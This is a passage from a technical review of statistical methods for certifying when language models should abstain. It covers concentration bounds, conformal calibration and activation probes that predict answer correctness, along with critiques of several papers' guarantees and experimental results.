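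The third bound comes from a betting game. As Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) roughly put it in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, a value of the mean is probably wrong if someone can make a lot of money by betting against it. In Kotte's version, a bettor starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the error rate is below α. With a target of 10% and the largest permitted stake, each right answer multiplies the money by 1.05 and each wrong one by 0.55, so it takes about twelve right answers to make up for one wrong one. If the true error rate is 10% or more, the game isn't profitable on average, and the chance of ever turning 1 unit into 10 is at most 10%. The procedure certifies the threshold if the bettor ends up with at least 1/δ, which is 10 units here. The bettor adjusts the stake to the losses seen so far, so the method takes the variance into account without a separate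 penalty. For the 40 errors in 500, the best constant stake would give a limit of about 10.9%, though a bettor who has to find that stake during the game does somewhat worse.

All three bounds are looser than the Clopper–Pearson limit of 9.8% for the same data. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) recommends always using that exact limit when answers are either right or wrong. Kotte's bounds also work with partial credit, but on the factual and multiple-choice questions they reduce coverage without any benefit.

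### 716 attempts at a certificate

Kotte tried to certify every available combination of model, dataset and score at targets of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, with δ at 10%. Of the 716 combinations, Hoeffding certified 51, empirical Bernstein 72 and betting 80. Bernstein certified every combination that Hoeffding did, and betting certified every combination that Bernstein did. On the test data, no certified threshold exceeded its target.

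Most of the certificates were for JSON, where there was hardly any need to abstain. The base errors in the table are averages over the five smaller models.

| Task | Combinations | Base error | Minimum abstention at 10% target | Hoeffding | Bernstein | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name extraction | 324 | 46% | 40% | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Factual questions | 160 | 62% | 58% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Multiple choice | 144 | 42% | 36% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
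| JSON extraction | 88 | 3% | 0% | 47 | 65 | 72 |

The minimum abstention rate can't explain why, at a 10% target, no score received a certificate on any task except JSON. On multiple-choice questions the minimum is 36%, so a perfect score would still let the model answer 64% of them. Weak ranking explains some of the failures, since the best score on the two multiple-choice sets had AUROCs of only 0.60 and 0.67. Kotte therefore goes too far in concluding that the ratio of base error to target determines the difficulty, and not the bound or the score.

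The search for a threshold probably explains some of it too. Kotte uses fixed-sequence testing, which stops at the first failure, and starts from the strictest threshold that at least 20 calibration answers pass. But with 20 answers, none of the three bounds can certify even a 20% target, even if all the answers are right. At a 10% target, Hoeffding's bound needs 150 answers with no errors. A score with finely spaced values at the top therefore fails at the first step, however well it ranks answers. Agreement among ten samples can take only eleven values, so hundreds of answers may tie for the top score, and the search can start with all of them. Probes produce finely spaced scores, so anyone certifying a probe this way should start from a larger group of answers and fix its size in advance.

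Kotte also tried the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which is tighter and close to the exact limit for right-or-wrong answers. It helped a little, certifying 94 combinations. Over five random splits of the data, 6 of the 479 thresholds it certified (1.3%) exceeded the target on the test data, well below the 10% that δ permits.

At looser targets more combinations qualified, and Hoeffding moved from last to first. Of the 179 combinations at each target, Hoeffding certified 42 at 30%, betting 41 and Bernstein 35. At 40% the counts were 57, 55 and 48. For right-or-wrong answers the variance is the error rate times one minus the error rate, so it approaches its maximum as the error rate nears 50%. The variance then does little to shrink Bernstein's first term, and the second term still raises the limit. For example, Qwen2.5-3B got 21.6% of 222 answers wrong on TriviaQA. With a 30% target, only Hoeffding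 certified this case, with a limit of 29.8%. The Bernstein limit was 31.6%, and betting also failed. The Clopper–Pearson limit would have been about 26%, so the reversal has more to do with the choice of bounds than with the difficulty of the task.

Many of the certificates at loose targets provide little information about the scores. For example, Qwen2.5-72B has a base error of 24% on CoNLL, so it met a 30% target by answering everything.

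### Combining scores and adding a probe

If different scores catch different errors, a combined score might rank answers better than any single one. Kotte trained a logistic regression on the available scores and tested it on separate data. The AUROC improved in 23 of 34 cases, but by only 0.004 on average over all 34. The largest gain was 0.062, and the largest loss was 0.154, on a small dataset where the regression had overfitted. The combined score received a certificate only where at least one single score also did. With the betting bound, it received one for 2 combinations, while at least one single score did for 13.

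A slightly better AUROC may therefore not yield a certificate, because AUROC averages over the whole ranking, while a strict target depends on the errors near the top. Training also uses up labelled data. Kotte had to use half of the calibration data to fit the regression, and a probe would likewise need labelled examples of its own. Agreement among samples needs no training, so in practice it could have used the full calibration set. For the comparison, Kotte gave the single scores the smaller set as well, so all of these counts are lower than they could be. The threshold search may also have put the combined score at a disadvantage, because that score was finely spaced.

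The result leaves open whether a probe would help, because all six scores summarise the same outputs, while a probe uses the model's internal states. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports that a probe combined with an entropy score usually ranked answers better than entropy alone. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, set a harder test by adding the hidden states only after combining token probabilities, agreement among samples, stated confidence and the text of the question and answer.

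On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, adding hidden states to the output signals raised the AUROC for detecting errors by 0.029 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.060 for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's gain fell to 0.039 when the output signals included the full response. On a second task, recalling catalogue numbers for attack techniques and software weaknesses, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004. The hidden states detected errors better on this task, but so did the output signals, and for Qwen the catalogue number alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. A probe's own AUROC is therefore a poor guide to how much it improves on the output signals. Li and colleagues didn't calibrate an abstention rule, so it is unknown whether gains of this size would raise coverage at a strict target.

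Kotte's semantic entropy scores are not a fair benchmark for probes. Their AUROC was close to chance (0.48 to 0.55) on every dataset except JSON, while agreement among the same ten samples reached 0.82 on TriviaQA. Kotte attributes the low scores to grouping answers only when their text matched exactly. That may be right for the factual questions, but it is less convincing for multiple choice, where semantic entropy was also near 0.5. Multiple-choice answers are single letters, so exact matching should lose almost nothing. Unless the samples contained more text than the letter, something else was probably wrong with the score.

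## Probes that predict a failure before the model answers

Every score in Kotte's study requires at least one finished answer, and four of the six require ten. A probe that reads the last token of the question, like the one Ghosh and colleagues trained, can score the question before the model generates any answer. If that score were accurate enough, a system could decline to answer using little more compute than it takes to read the question.

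### The first correctness probes

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters to estimate the probability that they would answer a question correctly. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, so a question with 20 right answers gave 20 positive training examples and 10 negative ones. An extra output on the network gave the estimate at the question's last token. Training changed the whole model along with this new output, so it wasn't quite a probe as the term is used now.

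On held-out trivia questions, the largest model's estimate had an AUROC of 0.864. The same estimate, trained only on trivia, did even better on arithmetic problems (0.928), but much worse on Python functions (0.687), GSM8K's school word problems (0.624) and a passage-completion test (0.606). The estimates were low for almost all the passages, so with a threshold chosen on trivia, the model would have declined to answer almost all of them. Training on several tasks at once fixed most of this.

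Kadavath and colleagues tested whether such an estimate reflects the particular model or only the difficulty of the question. They compared two models of the same size with different training data, on questions that only one of them got right. Each model's average estimate was about 6 percentage points higher on its own successes than on the other's, so most of the signal was probably general difficulty, which can be estimated without access to the activations. Models' verbal descriptions of themselves are even less model-specific. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that models' descriptions of their own behavior fit other models almost as well as themselves, and that frontier models are no better at this than smaller ones.

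Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, left the language model unchanged and trained a small neural network on its activations. The network classified finished statements, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba", as true or false from the activations at the end of the statement. They used 6,084 statements on six topics and tested on a topic left out of training. At the best of five layers, accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B. The same kind of classifier reached only 54% on sentence representations from BERT, an older and smaller language model, so the statements' wording was little help in telling true from false.

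The result was weaker on 245 sentences that OPT had generated. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, accuracy at the best layer was 64%, because the network classified too many plausible sentences as true. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the sentences to choose a new cut-off of about 0.88, and accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. Those 30% were in effect a calibration set, but about 74 sentences with no confidence limit can't guarantee anything.

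### Predicting behavior from the last input token

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, combined a probe on the question with a threshold and described the result as conformal. They used it mainly to save compute. A model prompted to explain its reasoning may write dozens of tokens before it gives an answer, and if a probe can predict that answer at the start, the system can skip the explanation.

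In one of their examples, the question is whether osteoclasts deposit bone or resorb it. Llama 3.1 8B first explains what these cells do and then picks the second option. The probe is a linear classifier applied to the output of the model's 18th layer (of 32) at the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Explanation". It is trained to predict which option the model eventually picks, right or wrong, so a program can extract the training labels from the model's answers without anyone grading them.

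Ashok and May then use a validation set to choose a confidence threshold. The probe gives a probability to every possible answer, and the highest of these is its confidence. They take the lowest threshold at which the probe's predictions match the model's actual answers on at least 90% of the validation questions where its confidence passes the threshold. In use, the system returns the probe's prediction if its confidence passes the threshold. Otherwise the model writes its explanation and answers as usual. If no threshold reaches 90%, the model answers every input itself.

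The tests covered 27 datasets across five tasks: multiple-choice questions (reduced to two options), sentiment, topic, toxicity and fact checking. The method cut computation, measured in tokens processed, by 65% on average and by at least 4.7%. Accuracy fell by 1.34 percentage points in the worst case and rose slightly on average. On the multiple-choice sets, the probe was confident on 37% of the questions.

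For multiple choice and sentiment, they also trained and calibrated the probe on all but one of the task's datasets and tested it on the one left out. On average, this saved 81% and lost 2.3 points of accuracy. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the method saved 68% and lost 0.4 points. The average saving was larger than in the earlier tests, possibly because the averages cover different datasets, but it is worth checking whether the probe grew more confident on unfamiliar data.

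The same recipe can warn of other behavior, including whether the model itself will decline:

| Behavior | Inputs decided by the probe | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Declining unanswerable questions (KnownUnknown) | over 15% | over 90% |
| Declining unanswerable questions (SelfAware) | over 44% | over 90% |
| Refusing malicious requests (WildJailbreak) | over 83% | over 90% |
| Failing to produce the required JSON | over 8% on two datasets, none on a third | at least 84% |
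| Giving a low-confidence answer | typically about 4% | high |

Among Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, the larger ones were easier to predict. Fewer than 1,000 training examples were often enough. Ashok and May also report that the probe does worse on longer outputs, but the correlation is only about −0.06, so length explains very little of the variation in its performance.

### What the 90% refers to

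Ashok and May cite the theorem for split conformal prediction, so the 90% would be the share of all inputs whose prediction set contains the right label. In their setup each set has one label or none, and an empty set counts as a miss. The guarantee could therefore hold at 90% only if the probe returned a label for at least 90% of inputs, and on the multiple-choice questions it did so for 37%.

The rule they actually use has a more useful target, which is agreement on the cases where the probe makes a prediction. But it treats the agreement measured on the validation set as the true rate. If the probe is right about nine of the ten validation questions that pass a threshold, the threshold qualifies, although the upper Clopper–Pearson limit on the error rate is about 34% at 90% confidence. The rule also searches many thresholds and keeps the lowest that passes, which favors thresholds that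 pass by chance. One would expect a shortfall like the one on the JSON task, where agreement was 84% against a target of 90%. With a confidence limit and a correction for the search, the same probe could have a real certificate.

Even then, the certificate would cover only how well the probe predicts the model's choice. Suppose the model picks the wrong option on 30% of the questions the probe decides, and the probe matches the model's choice on 90% of those questions. Up to 40% of the returned answers could then be wrong. With two options, the share could also be as low as 20%, because a probe that mispredicts a wrong answer returns the right one. Ashok and May found that the probe's misses tend to fall on questions the model gets wrong, which is why accuracy sometimes went up.

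The error rate of the whole system is at most the base error plus 10% of the share of inputs that the probe decides. That is a reasonable guarantee for a method meant to save compute, but it doesn't bound wrong answers, because nothing limits the base error. The system also adds no abstention, since the model answers the questions that the probe passes over. Declining those questions instead wouldn't help, because a model can be predictably wrong. If it always gives the same wrong answer to a trick question, the probe can learn to predict that answer perfectly.

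To bound the error rate of the answers, the probe would have to predict whether each answer is correct. Ashok and May tried this on the multiple-choice questions, and the probe's accuracy was close to random. They suggest that a probe can't find errors that the model has no information to recognize. This seems plausible for confident misconceptions, but accuracy may also have understated how useful the probe was. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 two-option questions and guesses on the other 40, getting 20 of those right. A probe that predicted an error on every guess and nowhere else would be right on 80 questions, the same number as a probe that never predicted an error. Its AUROC would still be 0.875, because it would rank every error above most of the correct answers.

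### Ranking questions before any answer exists

Open-ended questions avoid the problem of lucky guesses, and there the results are much better. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their probe is about as simple as a probe can be. They average the activations at the last token of the questions that the model answers correctly, average those of the questions it gets wrong, and take the difference of the two averages, w. With m as the midpoint between the averages, the score for a new question with activation h is

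w·(h − m) / ‖w‖,

which is how far h lies from the midpoint in the direction of the right answers. They trained it on TriviaQA, where 160 questions already gave a robust result and 2,560 did as well as the full 48,540.

They compared the probe with two alternatives. One was the model's stated confidence, and the other a classifier trained on the same trivia questions that sees only a numerical representation of the question's text, from a separate OpenAI model. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models, with all training on trivia:

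| Test questions | Probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

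On trivia, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models, and a version with decision trees beat it for all six. On the four other factual and arithmetic sets, the probe was best in 22 of 24 comparisons. The abstention guarantee holds when new questions resemble the calibration questions, but in that case a classifier without access to the model's internal states ranked the questions better. The probe did better on new kinds of question, for which a threshold calibrated on trivia comes with no guarantee. A more elaborate probe might have closed the gap on trivia, since Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose theirs to test whether the signal is linear, not to get the best score.

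The thresholds also transferred worse than the rankings. For Ministral 8B, the trivia probe ranked the questions about cities with an AUROC of 0.84, but its predictions of right or wrong, made with a threshold from the trivia data, were no better than chance. A probe trained on the cities got 77% right. For Llama 3.3 70B on simple arithmetic, the trivia probe had an AUROC of 0.835 but got 52% of its predictions right, compared with 94% for a probe trained on arithmetic. Choosing the threshold with a new set of labels could probably recover much of the lost accuracy without retraining the probe.

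The signal extended to sums such as 927 plus 855 but not to the word problems in GSM8K, so the failure is narrower than Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest when they conclude that the signal doesn't extend to mathematical reasoning. The prompt for the word problems included three examples that gave only a boxed number, with no working, and the models got between 11% and 44% of the problems right. A model that answers in one step may fail for different reasons than one that writes out its reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about probes on full solutions. Some information was present even on the word problems, as probes trained on GSM8K itself predicted correctly 65 to 67% of the time, against 50% for the trivia probes. Kadavath and colleagues let their model write out its reasoning, and their estimate rose from 0.624 to 0.752 on GSM8K after they trained it on other tasks besides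 trivia.

Any score computed from the question alone is also limited, because it can't distinguish a model's right answers to that question from its wrong ones. If a model with random sampling gets a question right six times in ten, the score is the same all ten times. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided this by turning off random sampling. A probe that reads the finished answer doesn't have this limit, but it can run only after the model has used the compute to generate that answer.

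Some of the models replied "I don't know" to certain questions although the prompt asked for an answer. These questions had the lowest scores, below those that the models tried to answer and got wrong. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as a sign that the probe measures confidence. But they counted these replies as errors, which makes the probe look slightly more useful than it is, since a system could catch them by reading the text. One of Mistral 7B's highest-scored errors was the birth year of A. A. Milne, which it put ten years too late. A question about a famous person can get a high score even when the model gets the particular fact wrong, and a strict threshold would not filter out such an error.

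### A third class for statements without support

A score that runs from wrong to right has no separate value for questions about which the model has learned nothing. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) argue in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that most truth probes have this flaw. A probe trained only on true and false statements still scores "Yabury is located in the Southern Zbemaku", which names two places that don't exist. The usual probe, based on a difference of averages, gave some statements like this high scores, when ideally they would be near the middle. This is a serious error for abstention, because the system would confidently return a claim the model has no support for.

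Their method, sAwMIL (sparse aware multiple-instance learning), reads complete statements instead of questions. It trains three linear probes, each of which separates one class of statement (true, false or neither) from the other two. Training covers every token, because the evidence may not be in the last one. "The city of Riga is in Latvia" can't be judged before the word "Latvia", so only tokens from that point on can serve as positive examples. Of those, the method keeps the ones with the strongest signal. A final step turns the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

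Conformal prediction then decides when to give a verdict. The misfit of a label is

(1 − (its probability − the highest probability among the other labels)) / 2.

If the probabilities are 0.70 for "true", 0.10 for "false" and 0.20 for "neither", the misfit of "true" is (1 − (0.70 − 0.20))/2, or 0.25. The misfits of "neither" and "false" are 0.75 and 0.80. The threshold is the 90th percentile of the correct labels' misfits in the calibration set. If the threshold is 0.40, only "true" passes, so the probe returns "true". If the probabilities are instead 0.45, 0.15 and 0.40, the lowest misfit is 0.475, so no label passes and the probe abstains. It also abstains if more than one label passes.

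How tightly this guarantee limits wrong verdicts depends on how good the probe is. The most probable label always has a misfit of at most 0.5, and the others have at least 0.5. If the threshold is below 0.5, at most one label can pass (ties aside). The correct label has to pass for 90% of statements, so wrong verdicts and abstentions together make up at most 10% of statements, and on average no more than a tenth of the verdicts are wrong. A weak probe has a threshold above 0.5, so several labels often pass. If it gives a verdict on only 40% of statements, the errors permitted on 10% of all statements can all fall among them, and a quarter of the verdicts may be wrong. The 10% is also an average over the three labels, but an abstention rule would mostly depend on the error rate among statements that the probe calls true.

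Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad evaluated the method on 16 open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, seven of them base models and nine tuned for chat or instructions. They wrote roughly 22,000 statements about the locations of cities, the uses of drugs and the meanings of words. The models had a distinct third signal for statements that are neither true nor false, and the signals for truth and falsehood were not always opposites. The signals were often strongest in the third quarter of the layers. Linear probes worked better on chat models than on base models, though some models may need nonlinear probes.

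Their main measure multiplies the correlation between verdicts and labels by the share of statements that get a verdict. A probe with a correlation of 0.9 that abstains half the time scores 0.45, the same as one with a correlation of 0.45 that never abstains. Someone who wants few errors would much prefer the first probe, so the measure can't replace coverage at a fixed error rate.

The statements in the third class all contain invented names, which a program built from letter sequences common in real names. The models had therefore very likely never learned anything about them, but a probe could do well by detecting unfamiliar names. Abstention is harder when a statement is about a real town or drug that the model has learned too little about. The datasets label such statements "true" or "false" because the labels come from a database, not from what the model has retained. To reduce this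 problem, the method leaves out training examples with a weak signal, but a verdict of "neither" on a real but obscure town still counts as an error in calibration and testing.

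## Abstention based on how layers change a representation

A typical probe trains a classifier to find which of the thousands of numbers in an activation vector matter. Xu and colleagues instead choose the features beforehand. They measure how each layer changes a token's vector and use the measurements to correct the model's own token probabilities. *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation* (2024) had already used average changes in size and angle between layers to judge whether a response is right. Xu and colleagues add a measure of how much learned knowledge contributes to the change. They claim to guarantee both how often the model answers and how often its answers are right. The first guarantee is sound, but the second is only an estimate with no safety margin, which a standard correction can fix.

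### Contribution, rotation and alignment

The first quantity is the contribution of the MLPs, also known as feed-forward blocks. These blocks seem to store much of a model's factual knowledge, so Xu and colleagues treat a large contribution as a sign that the model is using something it has learned. They measure the size of a vector by adding up the absolute values of its entries. Suppose an MLP adds (1, 1) to the vector (3, 1), which gives (4, 2), with a size of 6. Removing the MLP's part reduces the size by 2, while removing the other part reduces it by 4, so the MLP's contribution is 2/(2 + 4), or one third. The method also counts knowledge that MLPs added to earlier tokens and that attention carried to the last one.

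Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *ICR Probe* that a large MLP contribution may only reinforce information from the prompt, because the MLP works on a vector that already includes the attention block's output. Instead of using simple shares, they check whether the total change in a layer points towards the tokens that attention weights most. If it doesn't, they conclude that the MLP had the larger influence.

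The second quantity is rotation, the angle between the vector before and after a block. In the example, the vector turns by about 8 degrees. If the MLP had added (1.5, 0.5) instead, its contribution would still be one third, but the vector wouldn't turn at all. Rotation matters because stretching the final vector doesn't change the ranking of possible next tokens, so only a turn can change the top token. Xu and colleagues also prove that a small enough turn can't change the top token. Their printed condition is missing a factor of two, but this doesn't affect the method, which never uses it.

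They hypothesize that right answers tend to combine a large contribution with a large rotation. But a model can also draw strongly on misleading knowledge, so they add a third quantity, alignment. Activations for familiar inputs tend to point within a narrow cone of directions. For each layer, Xu and colleagues average the activations for questions the model answers correctly to get an in-distribution direction, and average those for questions it answers wrongly to get an out-of-distribution direction. They then measure a token's angle to each.

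These names are misleading, because a model can get a familiar question wrong and an unfamiliar one right. At every layer, the averages separate right answers from wrong ones, much like the difference-of-averages probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues. So the method is closer to an ordinary correctness probe than its geometric description suggests.

Xu and colleagues report that right answers lie closer to the in-distribution direction, but they checked this on the same questions they used to compute the two directions. Points tend to lie closer to an average that includes them, so some of the difference arises by construction. The later tests on separate questions don't have this problem.

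### Adjusting the token probabilities

For a model with 32 layers, the measurements come to 252 numbers per generated token. Xu and colleagues reduce these to two distances, one from typical tokens in right answers and one from typical tokens in wrong answers. They use the Mahalanobis distance,

√((v − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (v − m)),

where v holds the token's measurements, m their average over the group and S their covariance matrix. With a single measurement, this is just the number of standard deviations from the average. The general version also allows for measurements that vary together.

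A collection of decision trees, trained with the XGBoost library, then combines the two distances with the model's original confidence in the token to produce a corrected confidence. The final score is the perplexity of these corrected values. For example, if the trees lower token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 to 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, the perplexity rises from about 1.41 to about 2.0, and the rule becomes more likely to withhold the answer.

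The method needs many labelled questions. It uses 80% of each dataset to build the score, with 50% serving as a reference set for the averages and covariances and 30% training the trees. Calibration and testing get 10% each. By comparison, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probe already gave a robust result with 160 questions. The computation also grows with the square of the text's length, because the contribution measure compares pairs of tokens in every layer. This is a drawback for long mathematical solutions, for which sampling also takes the most compute.

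### Participation and correctness

The guarantee on participation, or coverage, needs no labels. As in split conformal prediction, the threshold is the score at rank (1 − α)(n + 1) among the n calibration questions. Here the score is the model's uncertainty, and α is the permitted abstention rate, not an error rate. With 99 calibration questions and α at 60%, the threshold is the 40th-lowest score, and the model answers 40% of new questions on average.

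That average is over possible calibration sets. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains that the rate for a particular set follows a beta distribution, and that the guarantee controls only the mean of that distribution. In the example, the standard deviation is about 5 percentage points, so a rule meant to answer 40% of questions could easily answer 35% or 45%.

For correctness, Xu and colleagues use Bayes' rule:

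P(right | answered) = P(answered | right) · P(right) / P(answered).

They replace P(answered | right) with 1 − β, a conformal lower bound on how often right answers pass the threshold. For P(right) they use c/n, where c is the number of right answers in the calibration set. P(answered) is 1 − α, apart from a small rounding term. The bound is then about

(1 − β) · (c/n) / (1 − α).

Suppose the model gets 60 of the 99 calibration questions right, and 36 of those 60 answers pass the threshold. The conformal bound for right answers is 36/61, or 59.0%, and c/n is 60/99, or 60.6%. The claimed minimum accuracy is 0.590 × 0.606 / 0.40, or 89.4%.

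But 36 of the 40 accepted calibration answers (90%) were right. The terms of the formula nearly cancel, leaving the observed accuracy minus about half a percentage point, which is almost no allowance for a lucky calibration set.

### Two errors in the proof

The derivation treats c/n as the probability of a right answer. Exchangeability implies only that c/n equals that probability on average over calibration sets. If the true accuracy is 60%, c/n for 99 independent questions has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points.

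The other error concerns β. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (Sarkar and Kuchibhotla, 2023) explains that a conformal bound holds for a level chosen before looking at the data, but not for one that depends on the data. Here α determines the threshold, and β then depends on where that threshold falls among the uncertainty scores of the calibration answers that are correct. If those scores happen to be unusually low, β comes out too small.

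A random score shows how much this matters. If a model is right 60% of the time and the score is pure noise, the accepted answers are also right 60% of the time. With 99 calibration questions and 40 accepted answers, the accuracy guaranteed by the formula is above 60% in about 44% of calibration sets and at least 69% in about 13%.

The correctness result is therefore a reasonable approximation that becomes more precise as the calibration set grows, but it is not a strict finite-sample guarantee. Asking only for a guarantee that holds on average over calibration sets, as Wang and colleagues do for selective risk, doesn't help, because their target is fixed in advance while the accuracy claimed here changes with each calibration set.

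The simplest repair is to drop Bayes' rule and calculate an exact binomial upper limit on the error rate among accepted answers. Dong and Shinnou prove that this works if the threshold is fixed in advance and the questions are drawn independently. In the example, the threshold is one of the calibration scores, so the answer with that score must be left out. The other 39 accepted answers are a fair sample of what the rule would accept. Even if all four errors are among them, the minimum accuracy is about 80% with 90% confidence, compared with 89.4% from the original formula. If an operator compares nine participation rates before choosing one, correcting for the multiple thresholds lowers the minimum to about 73%.

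One could instead keep Bayes' rule and put a separate confidence limit on each of its three terms. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla's method gives a limit for the first term that stays valid when β depends on the data. But the three margins add up, and with Sarkar and Kuchibhotla's simplest limit, the guaranteed accuracy in the example falls below 50%.

### Results on six datasets

Xu and colleagues tested three open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The datasets were Natural Questions, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), Simple Questions (facts from Wikidata), SciQ (science exam questions), GSM8K and CommonsenseQA. They compared their score with eight others:

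- perplexity
- SAR, which gives more weight to the relevant parts of an answer
- semantic entropy
- two scores based on attention patterns (Focus and Attention Score)
- two based on hidden states (Eigen Score and ATRMD)
- the model's own probability that its answer is true

The table gives the AUROC of the geometric score, with the best of the eight baselines in parentheses.

| Dataset | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3 8B |
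|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.83 (0.80) | 0.77 (0.77) | 0.77 (0.75) |
| TruthfulQA | 0.86 (0.70) | 0.88 (0.70) | 0.80 (0.67) |
| Simple Questions | 0.82 (0.73) | 0.81 (0.77) | 0.83 (0.74) |
| SciQ | 0.81 (0.75) | 0.82 (0.80) | 0.80 (0.72) |
| GSM8K | 0.71 (0.56) | 0.78 (0.77) | 0.68 (0.62) |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.72 (0.71) | 0.74 (0.69) | 0.71 (0.69) |

The geometric score was best or tied for best in all 18 cases, with an average lead of 0.07. The largest gains were on TruthfulQA, probably because a model can repeat a popular misconception with high confidence, which makes the error hard to detect from its output.

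The decision trees alone don't explain the gains. Xu and colleagues applied the same correction step to seven of the baselines, and it often made them worse. Corrected perplexity for Gemma, for example, had an AUROC of 0.50 on TruthfulQA and 0.52 on GSM8K. However, some large changes on TruthfulQA suggest that the results there are noisy. The correction lowered the AUROC of Gemma's own probability of being right from 0.70 to 0.56 and raised the AUROC of semantic entropy for Llama 3.2 3B from 0.48 to 0.72.

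In an ablation, Xu and colleagues tested four groups of measurements: contribution, rotation, and alignment with each of the two directions. They shuffled one group at a time among the test examples, and each shuffle hurt the ranking by a similar amount. The trained score therefore uses all four groups, but it may not need them all, because the measurements may overlap and a score retrained without one group could make up for the loss.

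The comparison also lacks an ordinary probe, meaning a classifier trained on raw activations to predict correctness. Eigen Score and ATRMD use hidden states, but neither is a probe of this kind. With 80% of the labels available for training, such a probe might do just as well. Zhang and colleagues compared their own layer-by-layer signal with one, the classifier of Azaria and Mitchell. Their signal had the higher AUROC in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and its average advantage over all 12 was 0.025. On TriviaQA, the classifier had the higher AUROC for two of the three models, with 0.82 against 0.77 for Qwen2.5 and 0.77 against 0.73 for Llama 3. Describing the changes between layers may therefore help, but the advantage over a simple probe is likely to be smaller than the advantages shown in the table.

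The grading may also inflate the accuracy figures. A program first measures how closely each answer matches the reference. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 then recheck the answers it marks wrong, and if both judge an answer right, it counts as right. They don't recheck the answers the program marks right, so this step can raise the measured accuracy but not lower it.

### Why 75% correct is not enough

Xu and colleagues' abstract gives a conditional correctness of 75%, meaning that 75% of accepted answers are right, but omits the corresponding coverage, the share of questions answered. The experiments tested coverage from 10% to 90%, with 1,000 random splits of the calibration and test questions for each method. Accuracy generally falls as coverage rises, until it reaches the model's ordinary accuracy, so readers can't judge much about the rule's usefulness from the 75% alone.

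The average also combines datasets on which the model's accuracy differs widely. The study also reports the area under the precision–recall curve, which roughly equals the model's accuracy when a score ranks answers at random. The baselines that ranked no better than chance therefore suggest that Gemma answered about 83% of SciQ and about 40% of Natural Questions correctly. Gemma would exceed 75% accuracy on SciQ without abstaining, but Kotte's formula implies that it would have to decline about 47% of Natural Questions to reach 75%, even with a score that ranked every correct answer above every wrong one.

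At 75% correctness, one accepted answer in four is wrong. If errors are independent, five accepted answers are all correct only about 24% of the time. Salem and colleagues, who cite uses such as medical questions and legal research as motivation, allow an error rate of at most 10%. Even that would be too high for drug doses unless someone checked every answer, in which case abstention would save little work.

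Certifying a much higher accuracy would also take more calibration data. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so a tenth of it gives about 82 for calibration, and at 10% participation the model answers about eight of them. Even if all eight answers are right, the exact lower limit on accuracy is only about 75% at 90% confidence. Certifying 99% accuracy at the same confidence level would take 230 accepted answers, all correct.

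## Certifying a probe on mathematics problems with few labels

Xu and colleagues could use 80% of each dataset to build their score because every question came with a reference answer. When an expert has to grade each answer by hand, there may be only a few hundred labels for training, calibration and testing together. Balaji examined how well certificates on selective risk work with so few labels, and included an ordinary probe among the scores, which directly tests whether a probe can support guaranteed abstention.

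### Seven models and five signals

Balaji ran seven open-weight models, with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, on the school math word problems in GSM8K. Their accuracy ranged from 33% to 91%. The models wrote out their reasoning, and the probe read the finished solution. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probe had done badly on these problems, but it read only the question, and their models answered without showing any working.

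A program can grade GSM8K answers, but Balaji used only 167 to 395 problems per model to imitate a small hand-graded set, which left 67 to 158 for calibration. Most of the study's roughly 37,000 graded solutions come from further experiments on other tasks and on picking the best of many solutions.

Each of the five signals scores a single solution with a logistic regression. They differ in what the regression sees:

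- **Confidence:** five summary statistics of the token log-probabilities.
- **Logit lens:** 51 features from a method that translates intermediate activations into words. The features describe how those words change from one reasoning step to the next.
- **Jacobian lens:** the same 51 features, with a translation fitted to each model.
- **Surface:** nine features of the written steps, computed from a separate model's sentence representations.
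- **Probe:** the mid-depth activations themselves, which are 2,048 to 8,192 numbers depending on the model.

Balaji calls the first four signals readable because a person can inspect their features. The two lenses also use internal states, so the most important comparison here is between the probe and confidence. None of the signals uses agreement among several solutions. Agreement separated right answers from wrong ones best in Ghosh and colleagues' comparison, and Lee and colleagues base their certificates for mathematics on it. Its absence is a serious gap, since Balaji had two to four solutions to each problem.

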